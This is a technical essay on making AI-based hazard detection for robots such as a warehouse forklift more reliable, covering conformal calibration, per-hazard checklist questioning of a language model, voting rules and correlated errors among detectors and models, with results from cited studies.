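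A task log is inadequate because it may confuse starting to rinse a cloth, finishing the rinse and getting the paint out. Tsai and colleagues propose storing each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for its present status and the evidence that would end it. The robot would have to consult this record even when it was irrelevant to the current task. They worry that memory designed for completing tasks will discard a fact once it is no longer useful for them. Tying the restriction to a particular object also matters, because finding a clean cloth that looks the same is not evidence that the painted one is clean.

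The paper reports no experiments but proposes one with washable paint and white fabric. The final scene would look the same in every trial, but the cleaning would have been verified, interrupted or merely recorded as complete, and the researchers would measure how much paint reached the fabric. Until someone runs the experiment, the case rests on the seemingly sound argument that changing the task does not change the condition of the cloth.

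Their argument concerns restrictions that an earlier event, such as a spill, has put in place. The hazard default goes further, since it treats a person as present in aisle 3 before anything has happened there. Both apply when the translator does report a person. Suppose it correctly turned the sentence about Sam, restocking "until seven", into a report. At seven o'clock, the core has evidence that Sam planned to leave but none that he has left. Clearances should therefore expire with time, but reports of hazards should not. A report should end only when later evidence accounts for it, for example when the supervisor sees Sam leave and then walks the aisle.

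### Setting a threshold for a clearance

Many detectors output a number instead of a yes or no. If a vision-language model puts the probability of a person in the aisle at 3%, the core needs a threshold to decide whether that is low enough to count as a denial. It can't rely on the 3% alone, because the model may also output 3% when it has missed someone who is there. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using the model's outputs on a calibration set, which is a set of past cases where the truth is known.

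Each past case has an input $x_i$, such as an image, and a true label $y_i$, here "person" or "empty". The method gives it a score for how badly the model did:

$$R_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigned to the true label. An image of a person that the model rated only 10% likely to contain one scores 0.9. For each label $y$, the threshold is then

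$$\hat q_y = \text{the } \lceil (n_y+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{th smallest value in } \{R_i : y_i = y\} \cup \{\infty\}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of past cases with that label, $\alpha$ is the error rate the engineers will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image $x$, a label stays possible if $1-\hat p(y \mid x) \le \hat q_y$. The detector denies that anybody is there only when "person" is no longer possible.

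Suppose the engineers have 99 images of people in the aisle and accept an error rate of 10%. The formula picks the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the detector clears the aisle when the model gives "person" a probability below 4%. If a new image of a person is comparable to the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and only ten of those places lie above the 90th score. The detector therefore wrongly clears at most 10% of occupied aisles, however bad the model's probabilities are.

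A poor model or too little data makes the threshold strict. With only eight images, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, which is treated as infinity, so the detector never clears anything. An error rate of $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples, so a rate of one in a thousand requires 999 images of people. Choosing the rate means weighing the harm of missing a person against that of stopping needlessly.

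Each label needs its own threshold because dangerous cases are usually rare. If 50 of 1,000 images show a person and the rest show empty aisles, a detector can miss all 50 people, make 50 mistakes on the empty aisles, and still be right 90% of the time. Limiting how often it misses people requires a threshold based on the images that show them.

### Results from a driving monitor

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a driving simulator. Its monitor receives an image from the front of the car with the planned path drawn on it, and judges whether the path is safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The two underlying models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, had no extra training for the task. The acceptable rate of missed dangers was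 10%.

The full method adds two steps to the formula above. First, a simple classifier estimates the danger from the model's internal state, because the model's stated probabilities predicted it poorly. Second, the method adjusts the thresholds for each scene, giving more weight to past scenes that resemble it. The test used 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from scenarios that were not in the calibration data.

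| Version of the monitor | Unsafe frames flagged, Qwen | Safe frames flagged, Qwen | Unsafe frames flagged, Cosmos | Safe frames flagged, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model's verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Full method, but one final correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, the same in every scene | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
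| Full method, but with the model's stated probabilities | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The raw models would be useless for clearing anything near people. The raw Qwen model flagged fewer than one in 20 of the paths that ended in a collision. The full method flagged about nine in ten with either model, but it also flagged about half of the safe frames. Calibration controls how many dangers are missed, while the number of false alarms depends on how well the scores separate danger from safety. The last row of the table is an extreme case, with nearly every danger flagged and almost nothing cleared.

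The percentages also don't show how often a clearance is wrong. With Qwen, the full method cleared roughly 6,400 frames, of which about 260, or one in 25, were unsafe. That share would be higher if unsafe frames were more common, even if the method missed the same proportion of them.

The guarantee behind the formula depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new case must be like one more draw from the same pile. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator data violated this assumption, because neighbouring frames from one drive resemble each other and the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration. As a result, separate thresholds of the basic kind flagged only 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe frames (third row of the table), when they should have flagged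 at least 90%, give or take chance. The full method came close to its target at 89.6%, but its results are sensitive to settings that the researchers chose, so that figure is a measurement from one simulator and not a mathematical guarantee.

The assumption would be less reliable in a warehouse for similar reasons. A hundred consecutive frames of Sam at one shelf are closer to one example than to a hundred, and new racking or winter light can make last summer's calibration unreliable. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all occasions when somebody is in the aisle. A detector could stay within its 10% limit on misses and still miss everyone who crouches at a low shelf.

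Calibration cannot make up for the blind corner either. If more than a tenth of the calibration images of occupied aisles have the person hidden behind racking, the model will score them much like empty aisles, and the threshold will become so strict that the detector clears almost nothing. Leaving those images out lets the detector clear aisles again, but the 10% limit then no longer applies to anyone in the corner. Before calibrating, the engineers have to use the aisle's layout to establish what the camera can see.

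## Asking the language model about each hazard separately

A clearance needs an explicit statement that the hazard is absent, and a translator given an open instruction such as "list the relevant facts" rarely produces one. Shift reports mostly record what happened, so the facts drawn from them are mostly about things that are present. Under the hazard default, the forklift waits whenever the translator's output doesn't mention a hazard, even if the report contains a sentence that could have helped to clear the aisle.

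Exhaustive querying replaces the open instruction with a checklist. A program sends the translator a separate question about each hazard relevant to the proposed action and requires an answer to each question.

### The checklist procedure

Suppose the core proposes `enter(aisle3)`. Before the core checks the plan's guard, the program takes these steps:

1. Look up the hazard predicates listed for the action. For entering an aisle A, they are `person_near(A)`, `spill(A)` and `unstable_load(A)`.
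2. Fill in the objects, here by replacing A with `aisle3`.
3. Ask one question per hazard, attaching the shift report and the camera descriptions. Accept only "present", "absent" or "unknown".
4. If the answer is "absent", require a quotation that shows it, and search the sources for those exact words. If they aren't there, change the answer to "unknown".
5. Change any blank, contradictory or malformed answer, such as "probably clear", to "unknown".
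6. Record "present" as `reported` and "absent" as `denied`. Record nothing for "unknown".

For the forklift, "present" doesn't need a quotation, because a mistaken "present" causes at most a needless wait. In the server room, a report of a trapped person opens the door, so "present" needs a quotation too.

On Sam's morning, suppose the report also contains the line "Pallets in aisles 1 to 4 strapped and checked at 4.40." The answers might be:

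```
person_near(aisle3)     present   "Sam is restocking the low shelves in aisle 3"
spill(aisle3)           unknown
unstable_load(aisle3)   absent    "Pallets in aisles 1 to 4 strapped and checked"
```

The core now has a report of a person, so the forklift waits. It has no record about a spill, so a spill counts as present until the floor scanner clears it. The report that there is no unstable load still has to meet the four conditions for a clearance, and it may be out of date because Sam has been moving goods in that aisle since the check.

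The default alone would also have kept the forklift out, but asking the question shows the supervisor the sentence about Sam instead of just "no clearance". The report would also override a false clear (a verdict that a present hazard is absent) from a camera that cannot see Sam.

Asking questions also adds a risk. A translator that outputs nothing about Sam cannot cause the aisle to be treated as clear, but one that has to answer a question about him can wrongly answer "absent". This error would be likely if the only choices were yes and no, because a translator that missed the sentence about Sam would have no harmless answer. The questions therefore allow "unknown" and require a quotation. In testing, the translator's overall accuracy matters much less than how often it answers "absent" about a hazard that is present and gives a quotation that passes the search.

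### What open extraction misses

Under an open instruction, the translator has to decide which sentences matter before it converts them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well six language models make that kind of decision. The models and a group of lay people read short scenarios, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

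The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published collections. Four of the six models beat the lay people at picking out the relevant features, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, stripped of morally loaded wording, with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did significantly worse than the lay people at picking these out. The gap was modest. Claude, the weakest, had a coefficient of −0.35 in the statistical model of the comparisons, meaning raters would prefer its list to the lay person's about 41% of the time. No model did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

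The line about hydraulic oil on the floor resembles the published scenarios because its wording points to the danger. The line about Sam restocking shelves resembles the unpublished ones, since it reads as a note about staffing. Asking the translator directly about people in aisle 3 means it doesn't have to recognise unprompted that this line also concerns safety.

The experiments don't test that remedy, and they have other limits. The scenarios all concerned relations between people, the models' writing style may have swayed the raters, and the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario. Comparable evidence is scarce. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of moral competence, and only one of them gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract what mattered.

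In household robotics, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* that 13 models often refused openly harmful commands but struggled with hazards that depended on the situation, such as toasting a sandwich still in its flammable wrapping.

A second model could compare the report with the extracted facts and list whatever is missing, while the open instruction stays the same. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version of this task. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and changes to code. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

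The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and none scored above 40% on the code. The models found added text far more easily. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems instead of removing lines, three models scored nearly 99.5%, compared with 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on removed lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern if the only gap is one sentence about Sam.

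Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh parts of their input against one another. A deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap:

| Model | Average score without markers | Average score with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
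| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The gains are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it, because a marker also shows where to look and how many lines to find. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score much higher. The difference between the scores for added and missing text is more informative than the scores themselves.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check AI-written clinical notes, points out that a checker cannot use markers showing where information is missing, because placing them would require already knowing where the gaps are. A hazard list avoids this problem because engineers can mark a place for each known hazard without knowing which ones will go unreported. A few lines of code can then find any places left blank.

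The same study comes closest to testing itemised questions against open ones. An automated search for a better checking prompt, which could write anything, produced one that went through the items one by one. This is encouraging, but clinical notes are very different from shift reports, and nobody appears to have compared the two methods directly on hazards. Anyone building the forklift should run that comparison on old reports whose hazards are already known.

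### Wrong answers to direct questions

Some vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to direct questions, a weakness known since at least 2023. That year, Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE, a test that asks these models whether particular objects, such as a chair, are in an image. Several models of that generation answered "yes" to nearly every question, including those about absent objects.

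A more recent result shows that at least one model still has the bias and that it depends on the input. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models as judges that either let a robot arm's action proceed or held it back. With images alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged every case as unsafe, so it caught all the hazards but would also have stopped every harmless action. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B caught only 24% of the unsafe cases from images alone. When the judges also received the written instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught 87% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, while Qwen3-VL-32B caught 83% and wrongly flagged 14%.

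A bias towards "yes" causes needless waiting if the program asks "Is anybody in aisle 3?", but false clears if it asks "Is aisle 3 clear of people?" The question should therefore be worded so that "yes" is the cautious answer. Labels such as "present" and "absent" avoid the word "yes", but a model might still favour one of them. Engineers can check for bias by asking the model both versions of the question about scenes they already know and counting how often its answers contradict each other.

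An average can also conceal a hazard that the model never catches. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B with both image and instruction:

| Type of hazard | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The property hazards include throwing away a wallet or a ring. The judge may not have classified a lost ring as unsafe, in which case asking about the object itself ("Is this item valuable?") might have worked better. Chen and colleagues asked for one overall verdict, so they did not test whether separate questions would have closed the gap. Their results do show that engineers need a separate error rate for each hazard.

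In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) also asked for one overall verdict. They gave three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, recordings of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. The models classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers tested 96 configurations in all, varying the number of past images and sometimes adding data on the robot's motion and distance from obstacles.

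No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments. The highest accuracy was 73.4%, but 71.6% of the 34,912 moments were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done nearly as well.

The same models often warned of unsafe events before they happened. For each of 24 selected configurations, Farooq and colleagues counted how many of 86 unsafe events followed a verdict of "potentially unsafe". The best configurations gave some warning before 84 of them. But most warnings came too early to count as useful. Even with the most generous time window, the best configuration gave a well-timed warning for only 19 events. It warned too early for 49, too late for 11 and not at all for 7.

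Some of this success probably comes from warning too often. One of the configurations that anticipated 84 events classified only 54.3% of all moments correctly. Even if it had misjudged every unsafe and potentially unsafe moment, it would still have had to misjudge at least 24% of the safe ones to score that low. Coverage also counts any warning before the event, even one that ended before the danger arrived.

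A machine with a hazard default treats "unsafe" and "potentially unsafe" the same way, because neither label permits it to proceed. It is therefore tolerable for a model to confuse these two labels, but not to answer "safe" when a person is in front of the machine. Recall of the "unsafe" label does not distinguish between these errors. The researchers also left the distances used for labelling out of the prompt, so the models had to judge what counted as extreme proximity. A checklist can instead use a definite condition, such as whether anybody is between the forklift and the pallet.

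A model may not answer "unknown" even when the prompt offers that option. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately measures how often a model's reasoning identifies that a question lacks necessary information and how often its final answer abstains. A translator could reason that the report never mentions the floor of aisle 3, then still answer that the spill is "absent". The quotation rule should catch this error, because the report contains no sentence about the floor to quote. The prompt can also help by stating when silence counts as evidence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests models with and without such a rule on whether finding nothing justifies a negative answer or only "unknown".

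The quotation rule cannot prevent a misreading. If the report says "aisle 3 clear after the delivery", meaning that the boxes have gone, the translator might quote it as proof that nobody is there, and the search would succeed because the words are in the report. A stricter program could accept a denial about people only from a fixed line on the report form, such as "Aisle walked, nobody present, gate shut", with a time and a signature. This is less convenient than ordinary prose, but it seems worth it when checking whether people are present.

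### Counting the questions

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how long a hazard list might be. Its system revises the safety rules of software agents and robots, using a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain. The robot predicates include `near_danger_zone` and `carrying_liquid`. Each predicate is a small program that returns true or false, so checking one takes very little compute, far less than asking a language model about it.

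With k predicates that each concern a single object, and n objects, there are k·n questions. For 24 predicates and 40 aisles, that makes 960. A predicate that relates two objects, such as `reacts_with(X, Y)` for stored chemicals, needs a question for every pair, so k of these require up to k·n² questions. Real lists will probably mix the two. Son and colleagues, for instance, score models separately on properties of single objects and on relations between them. With 20 single-object predicates, 4 relations and 40 objects, the total is

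$$20 \times 40 + 4 \times 40^2 = 800 + 6{,}400 = 7{,}200$$

and the four relations account for nearly nine-tenths of it. If a relation holds equally in both directions, asking once per pair roughly halves its share.

Restricting the questions to the proposed action eliminates many more of them. Sending the forklift into aisle 3 requires answers to three questions, whatever the size of the warehouse. If it is carrying a pallet of bleach, one argument of `reacts_with` is already known, so there is one question for each other object in the aisle instead of one for each pair. A program can read the relevant hazards from the plan's guard, provided the guard covers everything the action involves. If the route to aisle 3 crosses aisle 2, the questions have to cover aisle 2 as well.

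The program can also store answers for as long as the text stays the same. The shift report doesn't change between five o'clock and six, so the program doesn't need to ask the model about it again in that hour, but the clearances based on the report still expire.

Putting several questions in one prompt further reduces the amount of text the model has to process. Asking 24 questions separately about a 2,000-word report means processing the report 24 times, or 48,000 words instead of 2,000. However, in a batch, earlier answers can affect later ones, so a run of "absent" could make another "absent" more likely. The model could also skip a question, though the program would record the blank as "unknown". A reasonable compromise is to ask about people separately and batch the rest. Repeating the batch in a different order and accepting "absent" only when both answers are "absent" would catch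 some unstable answers, but the same model may well make the same mistake twice.

Putting the report first and the question last saves the most computation when a system can process shared opening text once and reuse the result. But this order may be less accurate. When Fu and colleagues moved their instructions from before the documents to after them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, though its score on code barely changed. Their task was finding missing lines, so the effect may not carry over to checklists, but it is easy to test before deciding to put the question last.

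### Hazards missing from the list

Suppose the shift report includes the line "smell of gas at the back of aisle 3, will look after break". The checklist has no question about gas, so the forklift drives in once other evidence rules out the three listed hazards. With an open instruction, the language model might have flagged the gas, so replacing that instruction entirely with a checklist can make the forklift less safe against unlisted hazards.

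AutoSpec doesn't solve this, because it revises rules by recombining predicates already in its library. If the library has no predicate for gas, AutoSpec won't add one.

The program can end with an open question, such as "What else in these sources could be harmed, or cause harm, if the forklift enters aisle 3?" An answer supported by a quotation becomes a report of an unlisted hazard, and the forklift waits until a person has looked. The answer "nothing" must not count as a clearance. The core therefore needs a separate rule:

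```
hazard(other(A)) :- reported(other(A)).
```

This category is an exception to the default. If `other(aisle3)` counted as present until ruled out, the forklift would never move, because no evidence can show that every unimagined hazard is absent. With this exception, the open question can only add stops.

How much it would catch is uncertain. It requires the translator to pick out what matters among irrelevant details, which some models did worse than lay people in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the three weaker models there, was notably good at identifying what further information would be useful. So it may help to ask the translator what somebody should check before the forklift goes in, as well as what could go wrong.

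False alarms could be the bigger problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a verification panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses in clinical notes but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A translator asked to list anything that might be dangerous could raise a similar excess of false alarms, and a forklift that stopped for all of them would deliver very little.

Requiring a quotation removes concerns with no basis in the text. The program can also ask the open question once per report instead of once per action and send the answers to the supervisor at the start of the shift. If the same concern repeatedly turns out to be real, the engineers can give it a predicate. The program then asks about it separately and treats it as present by default.

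## Combining independent detectors

A translator can quote a real sentence and still misread it, and a calibrated camera can still miss someone crouching at a low shelf. Engineers usually protect against such false clears by adding redundancy, giving the same job to more than one detector so that one can catch what another misses.

How much combining detectors helps depends on whether they miss people independently. This means that when somebody is in the aisle, learning that one detector has missed them doesn't change the probability that the other has too. Independent detectors should still agree most of the time, because both respond to whether anybody is there.

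### Voting rules

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of the people in the aisle and raise a false alarm in 5% of empty aisles. If the forklift enters only when both clear the aisle, it enters an occupied one only when both miss. With independent errors, the rates are

$$\text{missed: } 0.05^2 = 0.25\% \qquad\qquad \text{false alarms: } 1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

Suppose a forklift enters an aisle only when two independent detectors both report it clear, and each detector is wrong about 5% of occupied aisles and 5% of empty ones. The forklift then enters 0.25% of occupied aisles. It also stops at 9.75% of empty aisles, nearly double the rate with one detector, because either detector can stop it. If a clearance from either detector is enough, the forklift enters 9.75% of occupied aisles and stops at 0.25% of empty ones.

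A majority rule needs at least three detectors. With three of the same quality, again independent, the rates are:

| Rule | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only if all three clear | 0.01% | 14.26% |
| Clear if at least two clear | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Clear if any one clears | 14.26% | 0.01% |

A majority vote reduces both errors, so it is attractive when they are about equally serious. When missing a person is much worse than stopping, the case for the strict rule is stronger. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that the best rule for a given panel never becomes more lenient as wrong approvals become more serious. They also tested panels of language models that approved or rejected items. Choosing the rule by how serious each error was, instead of always using a majority, produced most of the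 improvement they measured.

The forklift's existing rule for clearances accepts any single source that meets the four conditions, although a report of a person overrides it. If every detector always answered "present" or "absent", that would amount to the strict rule. But the translator often answers "unknown", and then the camera can clear the aisle alone. Requiring two clearances takes one more rule:

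```
ruled_out(H) :- cleared_by(H, S1),
                cleared_by(H, S2),
                diverse(S1, S2).
```

`cleared_by` applies the four conditions to one source, and `diverse` lists the pairs of sources that engineers accept as different enough. Without the last line, `S1` and `S2` could both be the same camera, and its result would count twice.

### Common causes set a floor

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as racking that hides the same corner from two cameras. Both detectors then miss 0.5% of people for that reason alone. The other misses, 4.5% for each detector, still coincide only by chance:

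$$0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.045^2 = 0.005 + 0.002025 \approx 0.70\%$$

This is nearly three times the figure for independent detectors, and the shared cause accounts for about 70% of it.

The calculation uses the beta-factor model from functional safety, the engineering of automatic protective systems. The model deals with common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent detectors fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling them to a US study of reactor safety in 1975. The factor β is the share of a detector's failures that come from shared causes. If each of n detectors misses a proportion p of people, the strict rule misses

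$$P_n = \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^n$$

Adding detectors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. In the example, three detectors miss 0.51% of people and ten miss 0.50%. If false alarms are independent, the false alarm rate rises from 14% with three detectors to 40% with ten. To get below 0.5%, engineers have to remove shared causes or improve the individual detectors.

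Industrial versions of the formula also allow for how long a fault stays hidden. The safety-software vendor exida gives this one for two channels, either of which can shut a process down:

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{(\lambda_{DN}T)^2}{3} + \frac{\lambda_{DC}T}{2}$$

The left side is the average probability that the protection fails when needed. On the right, T is the time between tests, λ_DN is the rate of dangerous failures confined to one channel, and λ_DC is the rate of dangerous failures that affect both channels. Testing twice as often cuts the first term to a quarter but only halves the second.

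exida also points out that common causes help the opposite voting rule, under which both channels must call for a shutdown. The same happens in the warehouse if either detector can clear the aisle. When misses coincide, there are fewer occasions on which at least one detector misses, so the 9.75% falls to 9.30%.

The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. If dust blinds two of three sensors, the third could still stop the forklift, but the model counts all three as failed.

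### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Having separate people build each detector may not prevent shared mistakes. Software engineers tried this approach with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, a computer runs every version, and the majority answer wins. The promised gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

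Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all used the same specification but worked separately. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each version, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

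Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures had been independent, only about 127 inputs would have made more than one version fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence.

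One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed the fault to a weak understanding of geometry rather than to the specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed no proper development process, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, since different faults can make two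 programs fail on the same input. A later NASA-led study of 20 versions, with one of the critics on its team, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system unable to produce an answer has also failed. Neither point matters much for the forklift, because two detectors that both miss Sam give the same wrong result, "clear", and the forklift waits if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway that already ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed.

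The finding against independence has held up, but researchers took longer to agree on its practical importance. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), and Lyu had been one of the critics. Knight and Leveson had said only that N-version programming might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that it was useless.

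A recent repeat supports both parts of that position. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A single bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so voting mainly protected against one outlier. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, mostly because many agents had used the wrong circle in the same geometric test.

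### When language models miss the same things

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random guesses would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

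Flawed test questions may explain some of this agreement, as they did in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 study of shared errors in which all 37 models chose the same wrong answer to one question.

For hazards, it is more useful to measure how often models are wrong about the same cases. Two models that both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly always give the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' percentages don't apply directly. Li and Hai's panels are a closer match, with 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve items such as computer programs, some of which contained planted bugs.

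Li and Hai treat each vote as if the model gave the item a hidden score and approved it when the score fell below a cutoff. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0, their errors are independent. If the correlation is 1, equally accurate models fail on the same items. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and openly available models from separately developed lines had an average correlation of about 0.6.

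Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turns correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their average correlation was 0.39, so nine votes were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. The benchmark deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, which may have made the models look worse than they would on plainer questions.

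Similarly, Bugaud (2026) found in *Hidden Clones* that 17 vision-language models answering questions about images were worth about three independent voters. Models in the same family shared more errors than models in different families. But Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for ability and task, so choosing models from different families is weak evidence that they will make different mistakes.

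*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful figure. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, got wrong in the same way every time. This test is narrower than Kim and colleagues' because it doesn't count questions that the second model got wrong in another way or only some of the time.

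Most of these studies score a panel by its majority vote, which understates what the strict rule could do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The strict rule stops the forklift if even one model detects Sam, whereas a majority vote would discard that lone detection.

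In Kohli's study, all nine judges were wrong on only 5.1% of items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28.2%. However, on about 66% of items, at least one judge was right and at least one was wrong. These were three-way language questions, so the percentages won't transfer to detecting hazards in an aisle, but a large panel with a strict rule could leave the forklift waiting for much of the day.

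### Choosing the second detector

Asking the same model twice is the cheapest option but the least useful. It can expose answers that vary between attempts, but not the errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which appeared in all 15 repeat samples. Those errors were no rarer in larger models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in estimation problems, 30 answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models were worth only about 1.65.

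Rewording the question probably adds little independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by 12 models under three styles of prompt. The style made almost no difference to whether programs failed on the same tests. Voting among five programs from one model gave 24% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the programs came from a mix of models.

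The difference between a second model and another kind of sensor is easier to see with the two detectors that each miss 5% of people. The first two rows below apply Li and Hai's correlations to those detectors, and the third assumes that a tenth of the misses share a cause:

| Second detector | Assumption | People both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same language model again | Correlation of 1 | 5% |
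| A language model from another family | Correlation of 0.6 | About 1.6% |
| A different kind of sensor | β = 0.1 | 0.70% |
| A fully independent detector | No shared causes | 0.25% |

A second model is a real improvement if its errors overlap no more than this. But both models read the same shift report, so they could misread an ambiguous line such as "aisle 3 clear after the delivery" in the same way.

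A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, and a presence mat responds to weight on the floor. Neither depends on how the supervisor describes Sam. The scanner cannot detect somebody behind racking, and the mat cannot detect somebody standing beside it. But these failures have little to do with whether a sentence sounds like staffing news, so the sensor and the translator are unlikely to miss Sam for the same reason.

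A scanner at the mouth of the aisle would add little to a camera mounted beside it, because the same racking blocks both. A pressure mat along the shelves would complement either. Engineers also have to check for shared power supplies, network links and maintenance crews, because one fault or careless repair could disable two very different devices. If the fault only stops them from reporting, the default keeps the forklift out, but a fault that makes both report "clear" is dangerous.

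The most accurate detector is not necessarily the best one to add. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes this point in its title. Suppose the translator misses 5% of people and a second language model misses only 4%, but the translator also missed three-quarters of those. Together they miss 3%. Pairing the translator instead with a scanner that independently misses 10% would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.5%.

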